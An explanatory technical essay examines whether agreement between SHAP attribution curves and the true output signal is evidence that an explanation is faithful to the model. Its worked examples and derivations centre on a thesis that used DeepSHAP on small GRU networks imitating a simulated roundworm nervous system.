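# Agreement between attribution waveforms and the true output as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model

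## Background: signals, SHAP values and faithfulness

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs, giving each input a number for its share. A common method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. When a model predicts a signal over time, SHAP gives every input a share at every moment, and each input's shares form a curve. Sometimes these curves rise and fall with the signal that the model is supposed to reproduce. Some authors take this resemblance as evidence that the explanation reflects what the model computes. Zenário (2023) did so in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Multivariate Time Series Regression Models*, for a neural network that imitates the nervous system of a roundworm.

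### One model, two outputs

The models considered here take several input signals and return one output signal. The inputs might be electric currents into a few neurons, and the output the voltage of another neuron. Forecasting models have the same form. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that predicts the temperature over the next 24 hours from 24 hours of 14 weather measurements.

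Two different signals go by the name "output". The true output is the measured or simulated signal that the model learned to predict, and the predicted output is the signal that the model produces. Training pulls the second towards the first without making them identical. Take a toy model with two input signals, *a* and *b*, which computes 3*a* + *b* at every time step:

| Step | *a* | *b* | True output | Predicted output |
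|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model's output is one too low at step 1 and one too high at step 3. An explanation of the model at step 3 has to account for the model's output of 9, not the true output of 8.

### The SHAP value of a single prediction

Suppose that all inputs start out unknown and become known one at a time. Each time an input becomes known, the prediction moves. The size of the move usually depends on which inputs were known already, so a single order would be arbitrary, and the SHAP value of an input is its average move over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *d* inputs:

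$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* ranges over every group of inputs without *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest take values from some reference data. The bracket is the change in that average when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) derive it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by counting |*S*|! ways to arrange the inputs before *i*, (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and *d*! ways to arrange all *d* inputs.

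(Lundberg and Lee's own definition of *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction given the known inputs. Filling the gaps from reference data amounts to the same thing only when the inputs are independent of one another, which signals from one physical system often are not.)

Lundberg and Lee give an example that can be worked by hand. A sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. The problem is to divide the 2 between the two symptoms, which can be added in two orders.

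| Order | Move from fever | Move from cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | +2 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 | +2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Both symptoms get +1. The formula gives the same answer, since for two inputs both fractions equal one half. Taking the fever away from this patient would raise the score from 2 to 5, although the SHAP value of fever is positive. A SHAP value averages an input's effect over many partial situations, so it need not match the effect of removing that input from the full situation.

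### Completeness and the baseline

The totals in the right-hand column are all the same, and this is no accident. In any order, the moves lead from the prediction with nothing known to the prediction with everything known, so they always add up to the distance between the two. The average over orders inherits the property:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

This is completeness. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and the game-theory literature calls it efficiency. The first term on the right is the prediction under explanation. The second is the baseline, the average prediction on the reference data. The true output appears in neither term, nor anywhere else in the calculation. (There are relatives of SHAP for which this is false. Zhao and colleagues divide up the squared *error* of a forecast, which requires the true output, and they describe the result as an attribution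 of error, as opposed to an account of why the model made its prediction.)

The choice of reference data can change the SHAP values even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that computes *x*₁ · *x*₂. When both inputs equal 1, the prediction is 1. If the reference is (0, 0), whichever input is revealed second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a SHAP value of ½. If the reference is (1, 0), the first input already has its final value, so revealing it doesn't change the output in either order, and the SHAP values are 0 and 1.

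With several reference samples, one makes the comparison against each and averages the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that this is the correct procedure for this version of SHAP. For the two references just used, the averaged values are ¼ and ¾. The paper also describes a model that predicts death within fifteen years and explains its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When the reference is the general population, his age and sex contribute most. When the reference is other older men, his sex no longer contributes, his age contributes less, and his physical activity contributes much more. All of these numbers are legitimate SHAP values, but they are measured against different references, and a reader who does not know the reference data cannot tell which comparison a plot shows.

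### From values to curves

In the toy model each time step is a separate prediction, so each step has its own pair of SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The four steps serve as the reference data, so *a* averages 1, *b* averages 2, and the baseline is 5.

| Step | SHAP value of *a* | SHAP value of *b* | Sum | Predicted output − 5 |
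|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −2 |

The column for *a*, read downwards, is an attribution curve with the values −3, 3, 3, −3. If we plot it over the true output (2, 7, 8, 3), both lines jump up at step 2 and fall at step 4. The curve for *b* takes one small step up and stays there while the output falls. A reader would naturally conclude that *a* drives the output and *b* hardly matters, which is roughly right for this model.

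When SHAP values are plotted over the true output, readers compare the shapes of the curves, not their heights. SHAP values have the same units as the predicted output, but their zero line marks the baseline rather than an output of zero, so their curves can sit well below the signal and go negative even if the signal never does. From here on, "agreement" means that an attribution curve resembles the true output in shape, whether someone judges this by eye or computes a correlation coefficient.

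Real sequence models have memory, so the predicted output at one step can depend on inputs at many earlier steps. Each SHAP value therefore has two time stamps, the step when the input arrived and the step of the output it helped to produce. Two inputs over 1,000 steps, with 1,000 output steps, give two million SHAP values. Getting one curve per input requires summing over one of the two time axes, and the choice of axis changes the curve. For example, suppose a model repeats its input one step late and the reference is all zeros. If the input is a single pulse of height 1 at step 3, the predicted output is a single pulse at step 4, and the only nonzero SHAP value links input step 3 to output step 4.

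- Adding over input steps gives a curve in output time, with its peak at step 4. At every step the curves of all inputs together sum to the predicted output minus the baseline.
- Adding over output steps gives a curve in input time, with its peak at step 3. It shows when the influential input arrived, and its values do not sum to the predicted output at the same step. At step 3 the curve stands at 1 and the predicted output at 0.

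Both are reasonable things to plot. Only in the first do the curves obey completeness moment by moment.

One can also avoid the second time stamp by making all time steps of an input known at once. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) does something similar for medical survival models with inputs that do not vary in time. It uses one SHAP curve per patient characteristic, and at every time point the curves sum to the predicted survival probability minus its average. For input signals, Zhao and colleagues point out that making a whole input known at once is not interchangeable with summing over its single time steps, because the two calculations use different groups of known inputs.

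*A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (2026) observes that most of these methods explain each output time with a separate calculation. A curve over output time is therefore a series of separate explanations. If it looks smooth and wave-like, the smoothness comes from the model and its inputs, because SHAP doesn't connect one output time to the next.

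### DeepSHAP

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires a prediction for every possible group of known inputs. For the weather model above, with 14 inputs at 24 time steps, Zhao and colleagues put the number of groups at 2³³⁶. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, treating each nonlinear unit as a straight line between its values on a reference sample and on the input being explained. It then averages the results over many reference samples. According to the SHAP library's documentation, these averages still sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference samples.

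So the attributions sum to the correct total, but the way that total is divided among the inputs is less reliable. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepSHAP's values as biased estimates, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two networks that compute the same function may receive different attributions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

What would it mean for a set of curves to be right about the model? The usual vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who wrote about language models, though their definitions do not depend on language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a signal model means the computation that leads from the inputs to the predicted output. (An explanation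 can be faithful to more than one thing, and "reasoning process" leaves some of that open.)

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the text when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers. The example is contrived, but it shows that an explanation can track the truth quite well while having nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

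Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They reasonably list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that blur the two properties. To support SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the sickness score between fever and cough, and reported that the most common answer among 30 participants matched SHAP better than it matched rival methods. However, the rule behind the score was simple enough for participants to understand fully, whereas nobody looking at a neural network's attribution curves understands the network that well.

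Their second rule excludes tests that rely on human-provided "gold" labels, because it should be possible to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. A recorded voltage is a measurement, not a human label, so the rule does not strictly cover a comparison with the true output, but the reason behind it does seem to apply. At step 3 of the toy model, the SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's output, 9. An explanation that added up to the true output, 8, would match the data better but explain the model worse.

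Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation that people can read approximates something far more complicated, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does for some inputs. Every method therefore has counterexamples and fails a strict standard. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough to be useful. They left how to measure this as a challenge to the field. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same graded view.

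Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently. Agreement with the true output could be another proxy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* sets a sensible minimum for any proxy, which is that it must be able to refute the explanation.

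Agreement with the true output is evidence that a set of attribution curves is faithful only if more faithful curves show it more often than less faithful ones do. If both kinds show it equally often, it is not evidence either way. For a model that predicts a signal, the question is therefore whether agreement between its attribution curves and the true output makes it more likely that the curves reflect the model, and if so, by how much.

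## The roundworm study that made the inference

Zenário carried out the roundworm study for a November 2023 master's thesis at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. Most earlier work on explaining time-series models dealt with classification or forecasting. Zenário wanted to explain networks that convert several input signals into an output signal as both unfold, and chose DeepSHAP to do it.

### A simulated worm and four small networks

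The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. The signals in the study come from a detailed computer simulation of all 302 neurons and their 6,702 synapses, not from living worms. Barbulescu, Mestre and colleagues (2023) describe the simulation in *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system*. They fed varying electric currents into four simulated neurons, recorded the voltages of others for 500 milliseconds, and looked for a small network that could replace the slow simulation without using any information about the worm's wiring. Two members of that group supervised Zenário, who reused their data, so the "true output" in Zenário's study is a simulated voltage.

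The four inputs form two left-right pairs. PLML2 and PLMR are sensory neurons that respond to touch at the tail. AVBL and AVBR are interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. Mestre (2021), in *Modeling C. elegans Nervous System’s Behavior using Machine Learning Techniques*, describes this pair as driver cells for forward movement. The four outputs are the voltages of two motor neurons, DB1 and VB1, and two more interneurons, LUAL and PVR. Each of the 40 sequences has 1,000 steps and its own mixture of random pulses and ramps of current. Zenário used 20 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

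The networks are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a short list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This list is all it remembers of earlier inputs. A GRU controls the list with two "gates" that take values between 0 and 1. Apart from small differences in notation, these are the equations that Mestre, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) give in *Modelling Neuronal Behaviour with Time Series Regression*:

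$$\begin{aligned} z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\ r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\ \hat{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\ h_t &= (1 - z_t) \circ h_{t-1} + z_t \circ \hat{h}_t \end{aligned}$$

Here *x*ₜ holds the four input currents at step *t*, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. The network learns the weights *W* and *U* and the constants *b*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. The reset gate *r* controls how much of the old state enters a candidate for the new one. The update gate *z* then mixes the old state with the candidate. If an entry is 0.8 in the old state and 0.2 in the candidate, and its update gate value is 0.25, the new entry is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A final linear layer turns the hidden state into a predicted voltage.

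Very small GRUs are enough for this task. Barbulescu and colleagues report an average root-mean-square test error of 0.060 with two hidden units and 0.012 with four. A network with 64 units did slightly worse than one with four, probably because it overfitted. Their networks predicted all four voltages at once. The DeepSHAP software could not handle an output with one axis for time and another for neurons, so Zenário trained a separate network for each of the four output neurons, each with four hidden units and 125 parameters.

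### SHAP values with two time axes

All 20 training sequences served as reference data. Because the network makes a prediction at every step, the baseline is also a curve, with one average prediction for each of the 1,000 output steps. A positive SHAP value means that an input pushes the prediction above the average for that step. Changes in the baseline also affect the shape of the SHAP curves. If the predicted output stays at 0.05 while the baseline rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the sum of the SHAP values has to fall from 0.03 to zero.

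Zenário also tried a single training sequence as the reference. The baseline then coincided with the network's prediction for that sequence, and Zenário took this match as a sign that the reference would have been a good choice for explaining that sequence. The reference would have been useless for that purpose, because when a sequence is its own reference, making an input known changes nothing and every SHAP value is zero.

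For each network, DeepSHAP returned 40 million SHAP values in a 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 4 array, whose axes are the output step, the test sequence, the input step and the input neuron. Just under half of the values must be zero, because a GRU processes a sequence forwards and an input cannot affect an earlier output.

To draw one curve per input neuron, Zenário had to sum over one of the two time axes. When the effect of an input fades gradually, this choice changes the shape of the curve as well as its timing. Suppose that the output at each step is the current input plus half of the previous output, and that the reference is all zeros. For the input 4, 0, 2, 0 the output is 4, 2, 3, 1.5, and the SHAP values are:

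| | Input step 1 | Input step 2 | Input step 3 | Input step 4 | Sum over input steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output step 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Output step 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Output step 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Output step 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum over output steps | 7.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |

With a single input and a baseline of zero, the right-hand column exactly equals the predicted output, while the bottom row looks more like the input. But both curves fall, rise and fall again, as the output does, so someone who saw either one plotted over the output could reasonably say that the output follows it.

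Zenário describes the plotted curves as sums of SHAP values "through the 1000 time steps". That could mean input steps or output steps, since both axes are 1,000 steps long. Anyone with the array could tell which by checking whether the four plotted curves add up to the predicted output minus the baseline at every step. If they do, the sum ran over input steps, and completeness already makes some agreement with the output likely. Otherwise, agreement would be somewhat more surprising.

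### The curves drawn over the true output

For each output neuron, Zenário drew the four attribution curves for one test sequence and the true output in a single plot. These plots do not include the predicted output.

For DB1, the AVBR curve swings the most, followed by the AVBL curve, and the two PLM curves swing much less. All four take both positive and negative values. The true output peaks at step 200, when the AVBR curve is at about 0.2. The current into AVBR drops to zero at that step, and by step 300 the output has fallen and the AVBR curve is down to about −0.15. Similar drops follow at steps 500 and 800. Zenário writes that the true output follows the "waveform" of the AVB curves and infers that the network accurately captures the effect of these inputs. Zenário calls the consistent relationship between the curves and the true output "strong evidence of the features' importance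 and their impact on the model's predictions".

Zenário also describes the output as tending to increase when the AVB curves are positive and to decrease when they are negative. This differs from the claim that the curves have the same shape as the output, because a curve with that shape can be positive throughout a peak, even while the output is falling. At step 200, the AVBR curve is high and the output is at its maximum, which fits the claim about shape better.

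The AVBR curve also resembles the current into AVBR, as both climb three times. From this Zenário suspects a threshold effect, in which any current above zero raises the prediction and a current of exactly zero lowers it. There may be a threshold, but the curves would look much the same without one. Zero is below the average current in sequences full of pulses and ramps, so an input that raises the output will tend to get a negative SHAP value whenever it is off. The toy model 3*a* + *b* has no threshold, yet the SHAP value of *a* is −3 whenever *a* is zero.

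For LUAL, by contrast, PLML2 has the largest curve, PLMR is a distant second with mostly negative values, and the AVB curves are small. The true output again follows the largest curve. It reaches its maximum at step 300, while both PLM curves are positive, and falls when both are negative. Zenário reports a similar relationship for PVR, where the PLMR curve is largest, and for VB1, where the AVB curves are largest, and finds that these patterns hold across all ten test sequences.

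These results also make biological sense, because AVB neurons drive forward movement and the curves attribute the output of the two motor neurons mostly to them. A biologist would find this explanation plausible, but plausibility alone is weak evidence that it is faithful to the network, which has 125 parameters and no information about the worm's anatomy.

### Zeroing one input, then two

Besides agreement, Zenário used evidence from two ablation experiments, which ran the same trained networks on test data with some inputs removed. The first set one input neuron's current to zero and left the other three as they were. The second zeroed two neurons at a time, covering four of the six possible pairs: the PLM pair, the AVB pair, the two left-hand neurons (PLML2 and AVBL) and the two right-hand neurons (PLMR and AVBR).

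| Output neuron | Largest attribution curves | Most damaging single removal | Pair removals with poor predictions | Pair removals with good or acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | AVBR, then AVBL | AVBR | AVB pair, right pair | PLM pair, left pair |
| LUAL | PLML2, then PLMR | PLML2 | PLM pair, left pair | AVB pair, right pair |
| PVR | PLMR, then PLML2 | PLMR | PLM pair, right pair | AVB pair, left pair |
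| VB1 | AVB pair | AVBL early on, AVBR later | AVB pair throughout, left and right pairs for part of the time | PLM pair |

In the first three rows, the predictions were poor exactly when the removed pair included the input whose removal alone had done the most damage. For these outputs, the experiment with pairs mostly confirms the one with single inputs. It adds some detail for DB1, where removing both AVB neurons worsened the predictions more than removing AVBR alone.

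VB1 has no single decisive input. Without AVBL, the network predicted badly at first and well after step 200. Without AVBR, it predicted well until about step 100 and badly afterwards. So the two inputs matter at different times. PVR shows a weaker version of this pattern. Without PLMR, the network failed between steps 200 and 400 but did well elsewhere, and Zenário notes that removing PLML2 seemed to have roughly the reverse effect. Ranking the inputs over the whole sequence would hide these differences, which is a good reason to want attribution curves.

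Zenário judged the ablation results by eye, from plots of the predicted output over the true output, and described the predictions with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" without giving an error figure for each. The plots cover one of the ten test sequences. Zenário acknowledges that the other nine might behave differently, but answers that the SHAP results, at least, look alike in all ten. This shows only that the explanations are consistent across sequences, since the ablations meant to check them come from one sequence. The comparison is also coarse. It tests whether the inputs with the largest curves are those whose removal harms the predictions most, but not whether the height of a curve is right at any particular moment.

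Earlier experiments on the same data are consistent with this. Mestre trained new networks without the AVB inputs or without the PLM inputs and tested them on all ten test sequences. Without AVB, the networks still reproduced LUAL and PVR in every sequence, but they predicted DB1 and VB1 badly in seven, with some error in two and accurately in one. Without PLM, they failed on LUAL and PVR, and predicted DB1 and VB1 only with some error, in some of the runs, for five sequences. Barbulescu and colleagues report the same split between the outputs. (One of their sentences reverses the pairs, linking AVB to LUAL and PVR, which contradicts the results just before it.) However, a network trained without an input can learn to compensate using the others. These experiments therefore show which inputs carry information about which voltages in the simulation, but they are weaker evidence about what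 Zenário's trained networks do with all four inputs.

Zenário concludes that the ablations and the SHAP results agree, and writes in the thesis abstract that two experiments "validated" the use of SHAP. The confirmation is modest, but it is a real attempt to check the explanation against the networks' behaviour, and the thesis does not rely on the overlaid curves alone. Still, Zenário called the overlay strong evidence before turning to the ablations, so one can ask how strong it is on its own.

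### The inference written out

Zenário lists fidelity among the properties of a good explanation, meaning how well the explanation reflects the behaviour of the prediction model. This is close to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Zenário adds that if a model is accurate and an explanation of it has high fidelity, the explanation will also be accurate about the data. That is reasonable, but the argument from the overlay depends on the converse, that an explanation which matches the data is right about the model. An explanation could match the data for other reasons, so the argument needs a further premise to rule those out.

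For DB1, the full argument might go like this:

1. The attribution curves of AVBR and AVBL rise and fall with the true output. *(To be tested.)*
2. The predicted output closely follows the true output, so curves that resemble one also resemble the other.
3. Attribution curves that misrepresented the network would be much less likely to show this resemblance than curves that represented it correctly. *(To be tested.)*
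4. So the resemblance is strong evidence that the AVB curves represent correctly what the network does with these inputs. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. The AVB curves are the largest of the four.
6. If an input's attribution curve is both correct and large, the input is important to the network's predictions. *(To be tested.)*
7. Therefore the AVB inputs are important to the network's predictions of DB1. (From 4, 5 and 6.)

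Zenário states premises 1 and 5 and the conclusion. The other premises are a reconstruction of what would have to be true for the overlay to count as strong evidence. Premise 2 seems safe enough, since GRUs of this size reproduce the simulated voltages with small but nonzero errors. Premise 1 rests on a visual judgement of curves whose time axis is uncertain. Premise 6 depends on what "important" means. For example, in Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, fever has a positive SHAP value, but removing the fever raises the score.

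The inference depends mainly on premise 3, and nothing in the overlay supports it. Supporting it would require knowing what the curves of a wrong explanation look like when plotted over the same output, and Zenário plotted no such curves. The ablations do not support premise 3 either. They support the conclusion separately, so the AVB inputs may well be important for DB1 even if the resemblance between the curves and the true output is no evidence of it.

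## Why curves that sum to the prediction tend to follow the output

The overlay is evidence for an explanation only if wrong attribution curves would look different from right ones. Completeness makes this doubtful because it requires the curves to add up to the predicted output minus the baseline. At least one curve must therefore follow that total to some degree, however badly the explanation divides it among the inputs. A short derivation shows why this happens and when it extends to the true output.

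### The covariances have a fixed sum

Covariance measures whether two curves move together. It is the average, over all time steps, of the product of the two curves' deviations from their own means. The variance of a curve is its covariance with itself, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing the covariance of two curves by both of their standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1.

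Let *p*ⱼ(*t*) be the attribution curve of input *j*, and let *g*(*t*) be the predicted output minus the baseline. By completeness, the curves sum to *g* at every step. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(p_j, g) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_j p_j,\; g\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

The curves' covariances with *g* sum to the variance of *g*, which is positive unless *g* is flat, so at least one curve must covary positively with *g*. This follows from the curves having the right sum, not from the SHAP formula, so it holds for any division of the total, including absurd ones.

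In the toy model 3*a* + *b*, the predicted output minus the baseline was −4, 2, 4, −2, which has a variance of 10. The curve of *a* (−3, 3, 3, −3) has a covariance of 9 with it, and the curve of *b* (−1, −1, 1, 1) has a covariance of 1, so the covariances sum to the variance, as the identity states.

Readers of an overlay judge something closer to correlation than covariance. Write *s*ⱼ for the standard deviation of curve *j*, *s*_g for that of *g*, and *r*ⱼ for the correlation between the two. The identity becomes

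$$\sum_j r_j s_j = s_g \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \max_j r_j \;\ge\; \frac{s_g}{\sum_j s_j}$$

For the toy model, the lower bound on the better curve's correlation is 3.16 / (3 + 1) = 0.79, and the actual correlation is 0.95.

By the same algebra, if the curves are uncorrelated with one another, the covariance of each with *g* is its own variance, and *r*ⱼ equals *s*ⱼ/*s*_g. Larger curves therefore follow the total more closely. Zenário found that the true output follows the largest curves for all four output neurons. Roughly uncorrelated curves would produce this pattern however the total was divided, so it need not reflect anything specific to the networks.

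Large curves can cancel, so they don't always follow the output. Suppose the model is 5*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + *x*₃, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same signal, unrelated to *x*₃. The two largest curves then cancel and have no correlation with the output, while the small curve of *x*₃ equals it. The bound is weak here too, at 1/11 if all three inputs have a standard deviation of 1. So at least one curve must follow *g* to some degree, but it may not be the largest, and it may not follow *g* closely.

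Statisticians use a similar identity to divide up a model's accuracy. *R*² is the proportion of the variance in the true output that a model explains, and *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) connects the additivity of Shapley values with older methods for splitting *R*² among inputs. *qshap* (2026), a software package for models built from decision trees, calculates these shares directly. In its example, a model with nine inputs and 20,640 samples of housing data has an *R*² of 0.765, of which *qshap* assigns 0.466 to median income. The method forces the nine shares to add up to the total, so their sum is a useful check on the computation but not evidence that median income's share should be 0.466 rather than 0.3.

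### From the predicted output to the true output

So far the curves follow *g*, whereas Zenário's plots show them over the true output. Call the true output *y*, the baseline *b* and the model's error *e*, meaning the true output minus the predicted output. Then *y* = *g* + *b* + *e*, and

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(p_j, y) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Cov}(g, b) + \mathrm{Cov}(g, e)$$

In the toy model the baseline is constant, so the middle term is zero. The errors are 1, 0, −1, 0, which makes the last term −2. The covariances with the true output therefore sum to 8, with 7.5 from *a* and 0.5 from *b*. The model's errors lower the total slightly, but the curves together still follow the true output.

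The two extra terms can be negative, and the guarantee fails if they outweigh Var(*g*). This can't happen if *b* + *e* has a smaller standard deviation than *g*, as it does when the baseline is nearly constant and the model is accurate.

A moving baseline can break the guarantee even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose the baseline is 0, 2, 4, 2 and both the predicted and the true output are 1, 2, 3, 2. The output rises, but by less than it does on average in the reference data, so *g* is 1, 0, −1, 0. The variance of *g* is 0.5 and its covariance with the baseline is −1, so the attribution curves' covariances with the output sum to −0.5. At least one of them must therefore be negative, and someone looking at the overlay might well reject a correct explanation.

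A poor model can also make correct curves move against the true output on balance, even with a constant baseline. If the predicted output is 1, −1, 1, −1 and the true output is −1, 1, −1, 1, the total is 1 − 2 = −1. When the model's errors are smaller, comparing curves with the true output can still miss an input the model uses. Suppose the true output equals *x*₁ and the model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, where the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correct curve for *x*₁ matches the true output perfectly, while the correct curve for *x*₂ is uncorrelated with it, although the model depends equally on both inputs. The second curve shows where the model's error comes from, which is probably what a person debugging the model would most want to see.

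Neither problem looks serious for the roundworm networks. The voltage of LUAL climbs to about 1, while networks of this size had an average error of around 0.012. The baseline moves, but it is an average over 20 training sequences with randomly placed pulses and ramps. If the 20 predictions varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 1/√20, or 22%, of that of a single prediction. A trend common to all sequences, for example at the start of the simulation, would add to the baseline's movement, but it would have to be large to cancel the effect.

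DeepSHAP is a weaker point in this argument. Sarpong and Commey mark exact Shapley values as complete without qualification, but DeepSHAP as complete only under conditions such as a suitable architecture. A GRU multiplies signals by gates, so one should check the sum for such a network rather than assume it is right. If the curves miss the right total by a small amount, the discrepancy acts like another error term in the equation above, and the curves would still tend to follow the output.

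### The guarantee depends on the time axis

All of this requires the curves to sum to *g* at each moment. If φⱼ(*s*, *t*) is the SHAP value that links input *j* at step *s* to the output at step *t*, the two possible curves for input *j* are:

$$p_j(t) = \sum_s \phi_j(s,t) \qquad\qquad q_j(s) = \sum_t \phi_j(s,t)$$

The covariance identity applies to the curves *p*ⱼ, which are summed over input time. The curves *q*ⱼ, which are summed over output time, satisfy only a much weaker rule, that their total over all inputs and steps equals the total of *g* over all steps. This gives one equation for a whole recording, which does not restrict when the curves rise or fall.

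Correct curves of the second kind can even be the exact opposite of the output. Take the model that repeats its input one step late, with an all-zero reference, and feed it 1, 0, 1, 0:

| Step | Input | Output | Summed over input time | Summed over output time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both attribution curves come from the same correct SHAP values, but the first has a correlation of 1 with the output and the second −1.

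Even without the guarantee, the curve can still resemble the output. In the earlier example with a fading memory, where the input 4, 0, 2, 0 produced the output 4, 2, 3, 1.5, the curve summed over output time was 7.5, 0, 3, 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the output. When a model responds quickly relative to how fast its inputs change, a curve in input time will look much like a curve in output time. The roundworm inputs include pulses and ramps that last for hundreds of steps, so a short delay would hardly be visible in a plot of 1,000 steps.

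Even if Zenário's curves are sums over output time, their agreement with the output could come from slowly changing inputs that drive a fast-responding network. The agreement would then show that the influential inputs arrive shortly before the output moves, which is informative but doesn't establish that the curves are correct.

### One model, four explanations

A guarantee that some curve will follow the output would be a minor problem if wrong explanations followed the output less closely than right ones. A model with two inputs is enough to test whether they do. Let the model compute *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ over four steps, with *x*₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and *x*₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1). The output is 3, −1, 1, −3. With the four steps as reference data, both inputs and the baseline average zero. To exclude prediction error, let the true output equal the predicted output.

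Because the model is linear and both inputs average zero, the exact curves are simply 2*x*₁ and *x*₂. Here they are beside three wrong explanations, all of which sum to *f* at every step:

| Explanation | Curve for *x*₁ | Curve for *x*₂ | Correlations with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.894 and 0.447 |
| Swapped | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0.447 and 0.894 |
| Copying | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 2.7, −0.9, 0.9, −2.7 | 1 and 1 |
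| Noise | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2, 0, 2, −4 | 0 and 0.913 |

The swapped explanation gives each input the other's curve. Plotted over the output, it differs from the exact explanation only in the legend. The pair of correlations is the same, so a reader would conclude just as confidently that *x*₂ is the important input. The sizes of the exact curves do carry the correct information. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for inferring causal networks, uses the fact that for a linear model with independent, unit-variance inputs, the root-mean-square of an input's SHAP values equals the size of its weight. This gives 2 and 1 for the exact curves but 1 and 2 for the swapped curves, whose agreement with the output does not reveal the mistake.

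The copying explanation ignores the input values. It assigns 10% of the output to *x*₁ and 90% to *x*₂ at every step, and both curves get a perfect score. At step 2, *x*₁ is −1 and *x*₂ is 1, so *x*₁ lowers the output by 2 and *x*₂ raises it by 1. The copying explanation has both inputs lowering it, *x*₂ by 0.9. It scores higher than the exact explanation because a correlation of 1 requires a curve to be a rescaled copy of the output, possibly shifted up or down. Correct curves have this shape only when every input's contribution happens to rise and fall in proportion to the output. Choosing the explanation with the highest agreement would therefore usually give a wrong one.

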